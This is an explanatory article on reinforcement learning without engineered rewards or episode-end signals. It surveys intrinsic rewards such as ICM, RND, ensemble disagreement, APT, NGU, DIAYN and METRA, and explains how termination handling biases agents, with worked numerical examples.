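# Learning behaviour without engineered rewards or episode-end signals, and transferring it to tasks with rewards

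## Rewards, episodes and the idea of an unlabelled environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. The reward might be points in a game, metres walked by a robot or a bonus for reaching a goal, and a person normally writes the rule that produces it. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have removed that rule and had the program compute its own reward, for instance from how badly it predicts what happens next. Programs trained this way have learned to play parts of video games without receiving the score. This does not show whether such training also makes it easier to learn a task that does have a reward.

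### A paddle and a ball

In a simple video game, a ball bounces around a walled court and a paddle slides along the bottom edge. The learning program is the agent, and the court, ball and paddle make up its environment. At each time step, the agent picks an action (left, right or stay) and the game advances by one step. The state is everything that matters for what happens next, which here means the positions of the ball and paddle and the ball's speed and direction. The agent receives an observation, often just an image of the screen, which may not contain the full state. A single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so agents trained on video games usually receive the last few frames together. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and the agent learns by changing it.

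Suppose the designer pays a reward of 1 whenever the paddle hits the ball and 0 otherwise. The moves that matter come well before the hit, so the agent cannot simply maximise the next reward. It maximises the return, a sum over everything still to come:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so quicker success is worth slightly more. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also interprets γ as assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, which gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

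The value function is the expected return from a given state under a given policy. Suppose the ball is 15 steps from the paddle. For a policy that makes this hit and misses the next one, the value of the state is 0.86. For a policy that never misses, with the ball coming back every 20 steps, it is about 4.7. The state is the same in both cases, so a value estimate always applies to a particular policy.

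A learner could find these values by waiting for each rally to finish and adding up the rewards, but that is slow. Because the return satisfies Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, the learner can use its own estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards it has not yet seen. This is called bootstrapping. Suppose the network's estimate for the current state is 3.0. The paddle moves, no reward arrives, and the estimate for the new state is 4.0. With γ = 0.99, the target for the first state is 0 + 0.99 × 4.0 = 3.96, so the learner raises its estimate slightly from 3.0 towards that target. Over many such updates, the reward from a hit raises the estimates for earlier and earlier positions of the ball.

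When the paddle misses, the game puts the ball back in the centre and serves again. The period from serve to miss is an episode, and putting the ball back is a reset. In the standard treatment, no reward can follow the end of an episode, so the return from that point is zero. The game software therefore sends the learner a flag, usually named "done", when an episode ends, and the learner drops the bootstrapped term and uses the last reward alone. A game can also reset without sending the flag, in which case the learner treats the new serve as a continuation of what came before.

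Resets help an agent even if it never receives a "done" flag, for example when it starts afresh after every miss. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out that resets allow repeated practice from controlled starting conditions and can replenish resources or rescue an agent from a bad position.

### Why engineered rewards are expensive

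In a two-player game, a reward of 1 per hit would train the player to keep the rally going forever instead of winning the point. Rewarding only points won fixes this, but a beginner that moves at random may play for a long time before it wins any, and until then all its attempts score the same. Rewards that arrive often are called dense, and those that arrive rarely are called sparse.

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tested how well an agent learns when rewards are sparse. The agent had to find a vest in a nine-room map in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. It received a reward of 1 for finding the vest and nothing otherwise. When the agent started 270 steps away by the shortest route, a standard learning algorithm scored zero, but the same algorithm scored 100% once the researchers added a second reward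 that the agent computed for itself. From 350 steps away, the algorithm with the added reward reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, while the standard algorithm again never succeeded.

The usual remedy is to add extra rewards, such as a small one for keeping the paddle near the ball, but choosing them well takes skill and repeated trials. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) call this "a notoriously challenging engineering problem" and argue that writing dense rewards by hand for every environment does not scale. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) had made the same complaint about robots in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*. They wrote that hand-written rewards may be all right for one or two tasks, but a robot that learns throughout its life should eventually perform thousands. Each task would need its own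 reward function and often a series of easier practice versions, and people are poor judges of what will be easier for a machine.

All the hand-written rewards above are extrinsic, because the environment's designer supplies a number that scores progress on a task. An intrinsic reward is a number that the agent computes from its own experience. In the paddle game, the agent could train a second network to predict the next picture of the court and use the size of the prediction error as its reward. It would then receive a large reward when the ball came off the paddle at an unfamiliar angle, and a small one when the ball crossed an empty court, once the network had learned to predict that. Researchers usually call this kind of reward "curiosity". Another option is to reward the agent for reaching situations it has rarely visited. Neither rule depends on balls or paddles, so either can be used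 unchanged in a maze or a racing game, which makes it a generic reward function.

### What "unlabelled" means

Burda and colleagues describe an environment with no engineered reward function as "unlabeled", a term from other parts of machine learning. An image classifier trains on photographs that people have labelled. A language model can train on raw text, because the next word serves as the answer to be predicted. Labels are scarce and raw text is plentiful, so developers commonly train on raw text first and then on labelled data. An unlabelled environment is meant to serve the same purpose as raw text. It supplies observations and accepts actions, and the agent has to make its own training signal from them. A labelled environment has an extrinsic reward for a task that somebody cares about.

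Whether an environment counts as unlabelled depends on which signals the learner receives. The Atari games in the 2018 study all keep score, but Burda and colleagues withheld the scores during training and used them only to measure the agents' performance.

The comparison with text is also imperfect, because an agent's policy determines what data it gets, while a collection of text stays the same whatever the model does. Meinert and colleagues note that an agent that fails to explore therefore limits the evidence available for later learning. For example, an agent that keeps its paddle in a corner can collect many frames but learn very little about hitting balls. Someone also has to build each environment. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lay out their games to guide players through them, which might explain why seeking novelty so often raises the score. If so, a commercial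 game with its score hidden still contains a good deal of guidance from its designers.

### From curious controllers to 54 environments

The idea is much older than the 2018 study. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) described a controller paired with a world model, a learned predictor of how the environment responds to actions. In the basic version, which he had published shortly before, the controller earned reward whenever the model's prediction was wrong. As the model improved, the reward for a familiar situation disappeared and the controller moved on to something else, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

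Schmidhuber also saw the flaw in rewarding prediction error. If part of the environment is random, the model will keep making errors there, and the controller will keep collecting reward for unpredictable noise. In 1991 he proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. In an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic, the model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The experiment measured only the quality of the world model, and Schmidhuber did not then give the system a task.

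Researchers in developmental robotics, who build robots that learn somewhat as infants do, took the idea from psychology. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, reviewed psychologists' accounts of intrinsic motivation, the mechanism behind spontaneous exploration, and classified the computational versions. In an experiment they ran with Hafner, a Sony AIBO robot dog sat on a baby's play mat among toys and received reward for getting better at predicting. It could turn its head, bite and bash. In one run it first concentrated on looking around, then bit and bashed in no particular direction, and later aimed its bites at the toy it could bite and its blows at the toy it could knock. In 200 simulated repeats, every run reached a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% reached one of successful bashing. The behaviour looked purposeful even though there was no task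 reward, but the setup was very simple, with five numbers describing each action and three on-off sensors describing the result.

Pathak and colleagues applied the approach to video games, with pixels as the agent's input. Their module measured prediction error in a learned summary of the image, which left out details that the agent could neither affect nor be affected by. With no reward from the game, their agent crossed more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and learned to dodge and kill enemies. A pit 38% of the way through the level stopped it, because jumping the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

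A year later Burda and colleagues, including Pathak, extended this work to 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments the agents received neither an extrinsic reward nor an episode-end signal. Most of the paper examines what agents do, and what behaviour they acquire, when their only reward is intrinsic. The paper ends with a wider goal, which is to use many unlabelled environments to improve performance on a task of interest. Burda and colleagues described good performance under a generic reward function as "just the first step" and left transfer from unlabelled to labelled environments to future work.

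Researchers still have that goal. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties they would want in an agent that learns throughout its life, including the ability to acquire reusable knowledge and skills without rewards from the tasks where they later prove useful. They knew of no published evaluation in which a single agent had all ten, though existing methods may well have some.

### Two meanings of transfer

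"Transfer" can refer to two different changes, and results about one say little about the other.

In the first case, the environment stays the same but the reward is new. The agent has practised controlling the paddle on this court with an intrinsic reward, and a designer now rewards it for sending the ball into the left-hand corner. Whatever the agent has learned about how the ball moves is still true, but its value function is out of date because that function estimates future intrinsic reward.

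In the second, the environment itself changes. For example, the ball might be heavier, the walls moved or the colours different, so even the agent's predictions may fail. Murphy makes a similar distinction between giving an agent different goals in one environment and giving it different tasks, where the dynamics may change as well as the rewards. Video games that generate a new level for each episode are a common example of changing dynamics.

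Pathak and colleagues tested the second kind in *Super Mario Bros.*, with curiosity as the only reward throughout. An agent trained for 1.5 million iterations on Level 1 and another 1.5 million on Level 2 covered an average distance of 466 on Level 2. An agent trained only on Level 2 covered 400 after 1.5 million iterations and 456 after 3.5 million. Practice on the easier level clearly did no harm, but the gap between 466 and 456 is well within the margin of error. On Level 3, the Level 1 policy covered 319 with no further training and only 98 after more curiosity training there. They suggest that the agent got stuck at a hard spot where almost nothing was new to it any more, and that its policy decayed for lack of reward. Burda and colleagues also used only curiosity reward in their test on new Mario levels, so neither Mario experiment involved a task reward.

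In a 2017 experiment in VizDoom, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent by curiosity on one map, then moved it to another map with unfamiliar wall textures and added a reward for finding a vest. It learned faster and ended with a higher reward than an agent trained only on the second map with both the curiosity and vest rewards. This provided some evidence of transfer from an unlabelled to a labelled environment before the 2018 study, but only from one practice map to one task in the same game. Because the map and the reward changed together, the experiment does not show how much practice would have helped if only one of them had changed.

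## Removing the reward and the episode-end signal

An agent that never receives the score can still learn to score highly, because the "done" flag carries much of the same information. Burda and colleagues give the example of Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks and loses a life by missing the ball. Giving the agent a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive and 0 when it dies is enough to produce a high score, even though this reward doesn't depend on the bricks. The agent learns to prolong the episode by returning the ball, which also breaks bricks.

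### How a constant reward becomes a goal

Suppose the intrinsic reward is 0.1 at every step, so it carries no information. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that lives forever collects a return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. If the learner cuts the return at death, dying is worth 0, while living for another n steps is worth 10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is about 4 for 50 steps and 8.7 for 200. The agent therefore learns to survive for as long as it can. If the reward is −0.1 instead, living forever is worth −10 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent learns to die at once.

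Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies when experience never ends, because it adds c / (1 − γ) to every policy's return. When the return stops after n steps, the added amount is c(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ), which depends on n. The zero point of a curiosity reward is arbitrary, but when a "done" flag cuts off the return, the choice of zero point can determine whether the agent tries to prolong the episode or end it.

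Rewards based on prediction error usually encourage an agent to stay alive. Burda and colleagues used a squared error, which cannot be negative, and dividing it by a running standard deviation to keep its scale steady did not change its sign. If they had kept the episode-end signal, their agents would have received a survival bonus on top of the curiosity reward, and either could have caused a rise in game score.

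Designers of walking robots often add a survival bonus on purpose. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, alongside the usual reward for moving forward. It walked best with a bonus of 1. With no bonus it tended to fall forwards, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced on the spot instead of walking.

### The same bias in imitation learning

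Imitation learning has a version of this problem. In adversarial imitation, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for moves that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a move came from the expert, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and another is log D, which is always negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the positive reward acts as a survival bonus, while the negative one encourages the agent to end the episode early.

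In one test they used an untrained discriminator, which output 0.5 for every move and so gave a constant positive reward. They trained an agent with it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly. But it may not have moved forward. According to *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), the standard Hopper score includes a bonus for staying alive that adds up to 1,000 over a full episode, so an agent could reach that score by standing still.

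A positive reward also causes trouble when the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an expert that steps from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first step, 0.48 for the last and almost nothing for stepping back from state 2 to state 1. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77. An agent that steps back once and repeats the first step before going to the goal earns 1.06, so it learns to delay reaching the goal. On simulated robot-arm tasks that required speed, an agent trained with this reward failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations.

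One remedy is to add an artificial state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state from the ends of the expert's episodes, instead of assuming that everything after the end is worth zero. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) reports that this removes the bias both toward prolonging episodes and toward ending them early, though it requires modifying each environment to add the state. The method also needs an expert, so in an unlabelled environment, which has none, the value of dying has to come from another source.

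### Carrying the return through a reset

Burda and colleagues took that value from the game's opening state. The game returns there after a death, and their learner treats the return as one more step. The target for the last step before death is therefore r + γV(start) instead of r alone, where V(start) is the estimated value of the opening state.

With a constant reward of 0.1, every state is now worth 10, including the start, so the agent has no reason to prefer living or dying. It prefers one only if some parts of the game are more interesting than others. Suppose the agent knows the opening so well that its first 50 steps give a reward of only 0.02 each, while everything later gives 0.1. The start is then worth about 6.8. An agent exploring new territory worth 10 would lose about 3 by dying. An agent in a dead end that will give 0.02 forever has a value of only 2, so it does better to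 die and start again. If the learner cut the return at death, that agent would stay in the dead end.

Burda and colleagues found that their agents avoided dying, because death sent them back to the part of the game they could predict best.

Removing the episode-end signal can also improve exploration. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a novelty reward alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of connected rooms full of traps. Agents whose return continued past "game over" found more rooms than agents whose return stopped there. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 helped further, and one run found 21 rooms. The paper explains this with the example of a player attempting a risky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. She would be too cautious if she treated all novelty reward after a game over as zero, when she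 would really only lose the time spent replaying a familiar opening.

Someone who wants to train an agent this way needs to do four things:

1. Log the game's score for evaluation, and keep it away from the learner.
2. When the game ends, reset it and record the first frame of the new game as the observation that followed the last action.
3. Keep the bootstrapped term in every target, including the one that crosses the reset. Estimators that add up rewards over several steps must run across it too.
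4. Pay the intrinsic reward on the reset as on any other step.

The last step can cause a problem if the game picks its starting position at random. The prediction network may then never learn to predict what follows a death, and dying could become a steady source of reward.

This procedure suits only intrinsic rewards. If the return from game points also carried through a reset, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* work, Burda and colleagues therefore trained separate value estimates for the two kinds of reward and added them together, with only the extrinsic return stopping at game over. In the 54-environment study, the researchers restored the episode-end flag when they combined curiosity with game scores. So an agent pretrained without the flag may first encounter it at the same time as the task reward.

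### Time limits are a different kind of ending

Many environments also stop after a fixed number of steps, and the software often reports this with the same flag as a death. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that if the task could have continued, the learner should keep bootstrapping at the time limit from the value of the last state reached, rather than treat the limit as a death. With this correction, an agent trained on Hopper in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. Reda and colleagues found large gains from the same change, especially for the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, which often last until the limit.

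For tasks that really do end at a fixed time, Pardo and colleagues include a clock in the agent's observation. Their Hopper then learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, to gain a little extra distance.

| What happens | Target for the last step | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with the return cut | r | To survive if rewards are positive, to die if they are negative |
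| Death, with the return carried through the reset | r + γV(start) | To avoid death when the start is less interesting than carrying on |
| Time limit, with bootstrapping | r + γV(last state reached) | To act as if the episode had continued |

The two bootstrapped targets are not interchangeable. When a time limit ends an episode, the agent could have continued from the state it had reached. Using the value of the start state instead would undervalue that state, even if it offered many new things to see.

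### What still leaks

Even without the episode-end flag, the environment still resets at times determined by its designer. The most important case is early termination, which ends an episode as soon as the agent fails, for example by falling over. If the simulator resets a humanoid whenever its torso drops too low, nearly all the agent's practice takes place upright.

In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) measured the effect of early termination in three simulated robot tasks. Without it, a humanoid's score fell from 7,554 to 705 and a robot hand's from 38,777 to 0. The score of a four-legged robot called Anymal hardly changed, from −45 to −43, although the paper's text describes a significant benefit in all three tasks. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, a standard algorithm trained without the survival bonus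 learned to move a two-legged walker, a humanoid and Hopper only when falls ended the episode. All these agents had a task reward, so the size of the effect could be different for a curious agent.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Batra and colleagues removed the minimum torso height from a humanoid task while searching for varied ways of moving. The robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. The height limit was therefore partly responsible for upright walking on that task. Similarly, *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2021) credits early termination with teaching a curiosity-driven humanoid to balance, since its episodes began upright and ended when its hips tilted more than 15 degrees.

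Much of the apparent skill of the walker in Reda and colleagues' experiments also depended on its starting pose. The walker normally starts with its joints close to a standard pose. An agent trained this way scored 2,459 from that start, but only about 10 when its joints could start anywhere in their full range. An agent trained on the full range scored 585 on the same test.

The designer also chooses what the agent can do and observe. When Park and colleagues replaced the humanoid's scaled controls with raw motor torques, its score fell from 7,554 to 67. When they gave it the simulator's entire raw state instead of a prepared set of measurements, it scored 0. Burda and colleagues also made such choices for their juggling task, modifying an existing Pong environment to have one paddle and two balls and reducing its continuous controls to 25 possible actions. Both changes affect how easily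 an agent will discover that it can hit a ball, though neither rewards it for doing so.

An agent that learns a world model may have another way to recover the missing flag. Dreamer, a widely used system of this kind, trains its policy on imagined experience and includes a network that predicts whether the episode will continue. It uses that prediction to shrink the imagined rewards after a likely ending, which restores the calculation that the "done" flag provided. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in three versions of Dreamer, all of which kept this prediction. The comparison between rewards is fair, but it cannot show how much of the behaviour depended on information about endings. This limitation applies mainly to the experiments in Craftax, a survival game in which the character can die, because the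 other main test bed, the DeepMind Control Suite, has no deaths to predict.

### Which benchmarks end early

*DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) describes its tasks as having no terminal states, and uses episodes of 1,000 steps only because returns over an endless run are hard to measure. *dm_control* (2020) says that all but one group of tasks return a discount of 1 at every step, including the last, so a learner that uses this discount will bootstrap even when the episode ends. Other common benchmarks give the learner more built-in help.

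| Environment | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|
| Atari games | Game over |
| Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid in Gym-style suites | A fall |
| HalfCheetah in the same suites | Nothing, only a limit of 1,000 steps |
| Humanoid in IsaacGymEnvs | The torso drops below a set height |
| Anymal in IsaacGymEnvs | A part other than a foot touches the ground |
| AllegroHand in IsaacGymEnvs | The hand drops the object |
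| DeepMind Control Suite | Normally nothing, only the end of 1,000 steps |

Walking that emerges in the DeepMind Control Suite is therefore better evidence for curiosity than walking in an environment that resets on every fall. The Ant in the 2018 study learned something like walking, but resets after falls may have helped it, because it came from Roboschool, the family of environments that Reda and colleagues used.

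### Checking a claim that behaviour arose "without reward"

- Find out how the code computes the target when an episode ends. If it drops the bootstrapped term and the intrinsic reward is never negative, the agent has a survival bonus.
- Look for a control run with a constant reward of, say, 0.1 per step and everything else unchanged. Behaviour that also appears in this run does not need curiosity to explain it.
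- List every event that triggers a reset. A fall or a missed ball is a designer's definition of failure, so the best test is to train the agent again with episodes of fixed length.
- See how the agent performs from unusual starting positions, such as lying down.
- Compare it with an agent that acts at random using the same controls. This shows how much the environment and the choice of actions provide before any learning.
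- Check whether any other part of the system trains on the "done" flag, as Dreamer's continuation predictor does.
- Ask how the researchers chose the intrinsic reward, the training settings and the version of the agent they reported. If they picked whatever scored highest, the score influenced the result even though the agent never received it.

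## Choosing an intrinsic reward and training on it

Without the score and the "done" flag, everything the agent learns depends on the reward it computes for itself. Researchers have proposed dozens of rules for computing this reward. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) implemented eight of them on the same learning algorithm and sorted them into three families. The first rewards the agent for experiences that a learned model predicts badly, the second for covering as many different states as possible, and the third for learning behaviours with distinct and reliable effects.

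Most of these rules compute the reward from features instead of the raw image. A network, written φ, turns each observation into these features, a list of numbers (512 in the 2018 study). The examples below use two numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

### Rewards for prediction error

The simplest rule uses a forward model f, a network that takes the current state s and action a and predicts the features of the next state s′. The reward is the squared error:

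r = ||f(s, a) − φ(s′)||²

Suppose the ball comes off the paddle at an unfamiliar angle. The model predicts (0.5, 0.2), but the features of the next frame are (0.9, −0.1), so the reward is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. After many similar hits, the model predicts (0.8, 0.0), and the reward drops to 0.02. The reward is highest for unfamiliar or complicated events. As in Schmidhuber's early system, it fades once the model can predict an outcome but persists where the outcome is random. Researchers now call this flaw the noisy-TV problem.

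The choice of φ matters a lot. Pathak and colleagues (2017) gave the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will go, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels would keep watching the tree, even though the leaves don't affect it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) filters out such details by learning φ while training a network to predict, from φ(s) and φ(s′), which action the agent took between the two states. The leaves don't help with this prediction, so the training doesn't push φ to encode them. ICM trains this "inverse dynamics" model alongside the forward model, and the reward is the forward model's error times a constant.

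Random network distillation (RND) does without a forward model. It uses two networks that both take an observation x. The target network g has random weights that never change. The predictor ĝ trains on the agent's experience to reproduce the target's output, and the reward is its error:

r = ||ĝ(x) − g(x)||²

If the target maps the image of a new room to (1.2, −0.4) and the predictor outputs (0.2, 0.1), the reward is 1.25. Once the predictor has learned to output (1.1, −0.4) for that room, the reward is 0.01. The target's output has no meaning in itself and only gives the predictor something to learn about each observation, so that a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation.

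Burda and colleagues, who introduced RND, list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. The network may have trained on too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the network may lack the information or capacity to predict it, or training may have failed to find a good fit. Only the lack of examples indicates novelty. RND rules out randomness and lack of capacity, because the target is a fixed function of the observation and the predictor can represent it. In one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the RND reward jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object.

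A predictor could learn to copy the target on every input, and then nothing would count as new. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on unseen images of that digit fell only as the number of examples grew. Training on *Montezuma's Revenge* runs for billions of frames, though, and *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the reward's eventual disappearance as a serious drawback of RND, along with RND's sensitivity to how the random network is initialised. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar states.

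Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, went back to the forward model but trained five of them. Each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = (1/K) Σₖ ||fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)||²

Here K is the number of models and f̄ is their average prediction. If the result of a coin flip appears in the features as 0 or 1, the best a single model can do is predict 0.5. That is wrong by 0.5 every time, so its squared error stays at 0.25. Five models with little experience might predict 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a disagreement reward of 0.076. After enough flips all five predict about 0.5, and the reward goes to zero even though the coin is as random as before.

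The rule has to compare the models' predictions, not their errors. Two models that predict 0.4 and 0.6 when the answer is 0.5 have errors of the same size but disagree. When the researchers rewarded the variance of the errors, their agents did significantly worse on Atari games. Five models also need more parameters than one. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports 26.47 million parameters for its disagreement ensemble, compared with 2.65 million for ICM's forward model and 2.21 million for its features.

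None of these rules bases the reward on anything beyond the next step. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards states whose longer-term future is hard to predict.

### Rewards for coverage

A coverage reward is higher when the agent spreads its time over more states, whether or not it can predict what happens there. Spread is usually measured by the entropy of the state occupancy, H = −Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s. In a world of four rooms, an agent that divides its time equally has an entropy of log 4 = 1.39. An agent that spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.17.

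In a small world, the agent could count its visits to each state and give itself a reward of 1/√n on the nth visit. With images this fails, because most images appear only once. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, used distances instead. Their method, APT (Active Pre-Training), compares the features z of the new state with a random batch of past states and finds the k nearest ones:

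r = log(1 + (1/k) Σⱼ ||z − zⱼ||ᵐ)

Here zⱼ is the jth of these neighbours and m is the number of features. With two features and three neighbours, distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 give a reward of log 1.03 = 0.03, while distances of 2, 3 and 3 give log 8.33 = 2.12.

Distances are useful only if similar situations have similar features. Liu and Abbeel trained φ by contrastive learning, which makes two slightly altered copies of a frame (shifted, or with different colours) and trains the network to give the copies similar features and other frames different ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) describes the circular problem this creates: the agent needs good features to find varied experience, but it can learn them only from varied experience. The paper's method, ProtoRL, learns the features and how to explore at the same time.

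Yarats and colleagues also found that rewards from a random batch are erratic. When an agent has just discovered an area, few of its memories come from there, and a random batch may contain none of them. A state whose true nearest neighbour is 0.2 away could then receive a reward based on a distance of 3. ProtoRL therefore learns 512 reference points, or prototypes, and spreads them over the agent's experience by assigning an equal share of each training batch to each one. It then picks four past states for every prototype and measures distances within this more balanced set:

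r = ||z − NNₖ(z)||

where NNₖ(z) is the kth nearest of these states. The resulting estimates varied less than those from random batches, and in pretraining the agents covered more of the state space than the other methods in the study.

Neither reward need fade to zero, because each compares a new state with a limited number of past states, and these remain some distance apart however long training lasts. As coverage becomes more even, the reward does too, until no area gives much more than another.

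Never Give Up (NGU) combines coverage within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime. As Keller and colleagues describe it, the reward is a product:

r = r(episode) × r(lifetime)

The episode factor is high when the current state differs from other recent ones, as measured with inverse-dynamics features. The lifetime factor is an RND error, which Keller and colleagues cap at 5. Suppose the episode factor is 0.8 when the agent enters a room and 0.1 after it has stood there for a while, and the lifetime factor is 3 for a rarely visited room and 1 for a familiar one. The agent earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for entering the rare room and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for lingering there. Entering the familiar room still earns 0.8, so the agent is rewarded for crossing familiar rooms on the way to new ones. The lifetime factor fades with training, while the episode factor resets every episode.

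Clearing the agent's short-term memory at every reset needs care in an unlabelled environment, because it makes the reward depend on when episodes end, even though the learner never receives a "done" flag. In Keller and colleagues' version, the agent compares each state only with earlier states in the same stretch of experience. Imagined stretches last 15 steps, so within them the agent can detect only very recent repetition.

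### Rewards for control

Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about from where it is. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's action A and the state S′ that follows:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the action. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. On an open floor, an agent with four moves can reach four different squares, so its empowerment is log 4 = 1.39. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave it where it is, so there are three possible outcomes and its empowerment is log 3 = 1.10. In a hole where its actions have no effect, its empowerment is zero. This reward therefore leads the agent towards positions with many options, and it does not fade, because familiarity doesn't reduce the number of options.

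Computing it is much harder when there are many possible actions and the effects unfold over many steps. Mohamed and colleagues describe the full problem as intractable. Keller and colleagues tested versions that look one step ahead and use further approximations, so their results provide little evidence about the full version.

"Diversity is all you need" (DIAYN) applies a similar idea to whole behaviours. The policy receives an extra input z, the skill, which the training program draws at random and keeps fixed for an episode. A second network, the discriminator q, looks at the current state and guesses which skill is active. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, use the reward:

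r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, a state that leaves the discriminator guessing at 25% earns nothing. If it gives the correct skill 90%, the reward is 1.28, and if it gives the correct skill only 5%, the reward is −1.61. This reward grows during training, because the policy and the discriminator have the same aim. The policy seeks out states that give the skill away, and the discriminator gets better at recognising them.

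The discriminator identifies skills from states because only the effects of an action matter. If a robot arm grips a cup harder and the cup does not move, nothing visible has changed. Eysenbach and colleagues also add a small bonus for acting randomly within each skill. A skill that includes random movement has to stay in states well away from those of other skills, or the discriminator will confuse them. They also keep every skill equally likely throughout training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned the probabilities during training, and on the simulated robot HalfCheetah it soon drew only a handful of skills, because those that were already distinct got more practice and left the others too little to improve.

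DIAYN can settle for very small differences, however. Suppose one skill moves a robot a centimetre to the left and another moves it a centimetre to the right. If the discriminator can tell them apart perfectly, both earn the maximum, exactly as they would for crossing the room in opposite directions. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, trace the problem to mutual information itself, which has no notion of distance. They propose rewarding distance travelled in a learned feature space:

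r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z, with ||φ(s′) − φ(s)|| ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart

In METRA, z is a direction in feature space. For z = (1, 0), a step that takes the features from (3.0, 2.0) to (3.8, 2.3) earns a reward of 0.8, and the reverse step earns −0.8. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the net distance travelled in direction z, so moving back and forth between the same two states earns a total of zero.

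The limit of 1 stops φ from inflating the reward by stretching its scale. φ can place two states 50 units apart only if getting from one to the other takes at least 50 steps. Training therefore pushes φ to use its few numbers to represent changes that take many steps. For a walking robot, that means its position on the floor rather than the angle of a knee, which can swing back within a few steps. The skills then move the robot in all directions without covering every possible leg pose. Park and colleagues argue that covering every pose is infeasible in a large state space, but such skills may be less helpful for a later task that depends on small, precise movements.

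| Reward | What the agent earns it for | Does it fade? | What it adds to the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | Outcomes that the forward model predicts badly | Yes, except where outcomes are random | An inverse model and a forward model |
| RND | Observations unlike earlier ones | Yes | A fixed network and a predictor |
| Disagreement | Actions whose results the models predict differently | Yes, even where outcomes are random | Several forward models |
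| APT | States far from remembered ones | It evens out | Feature learning and a search for neighbours |
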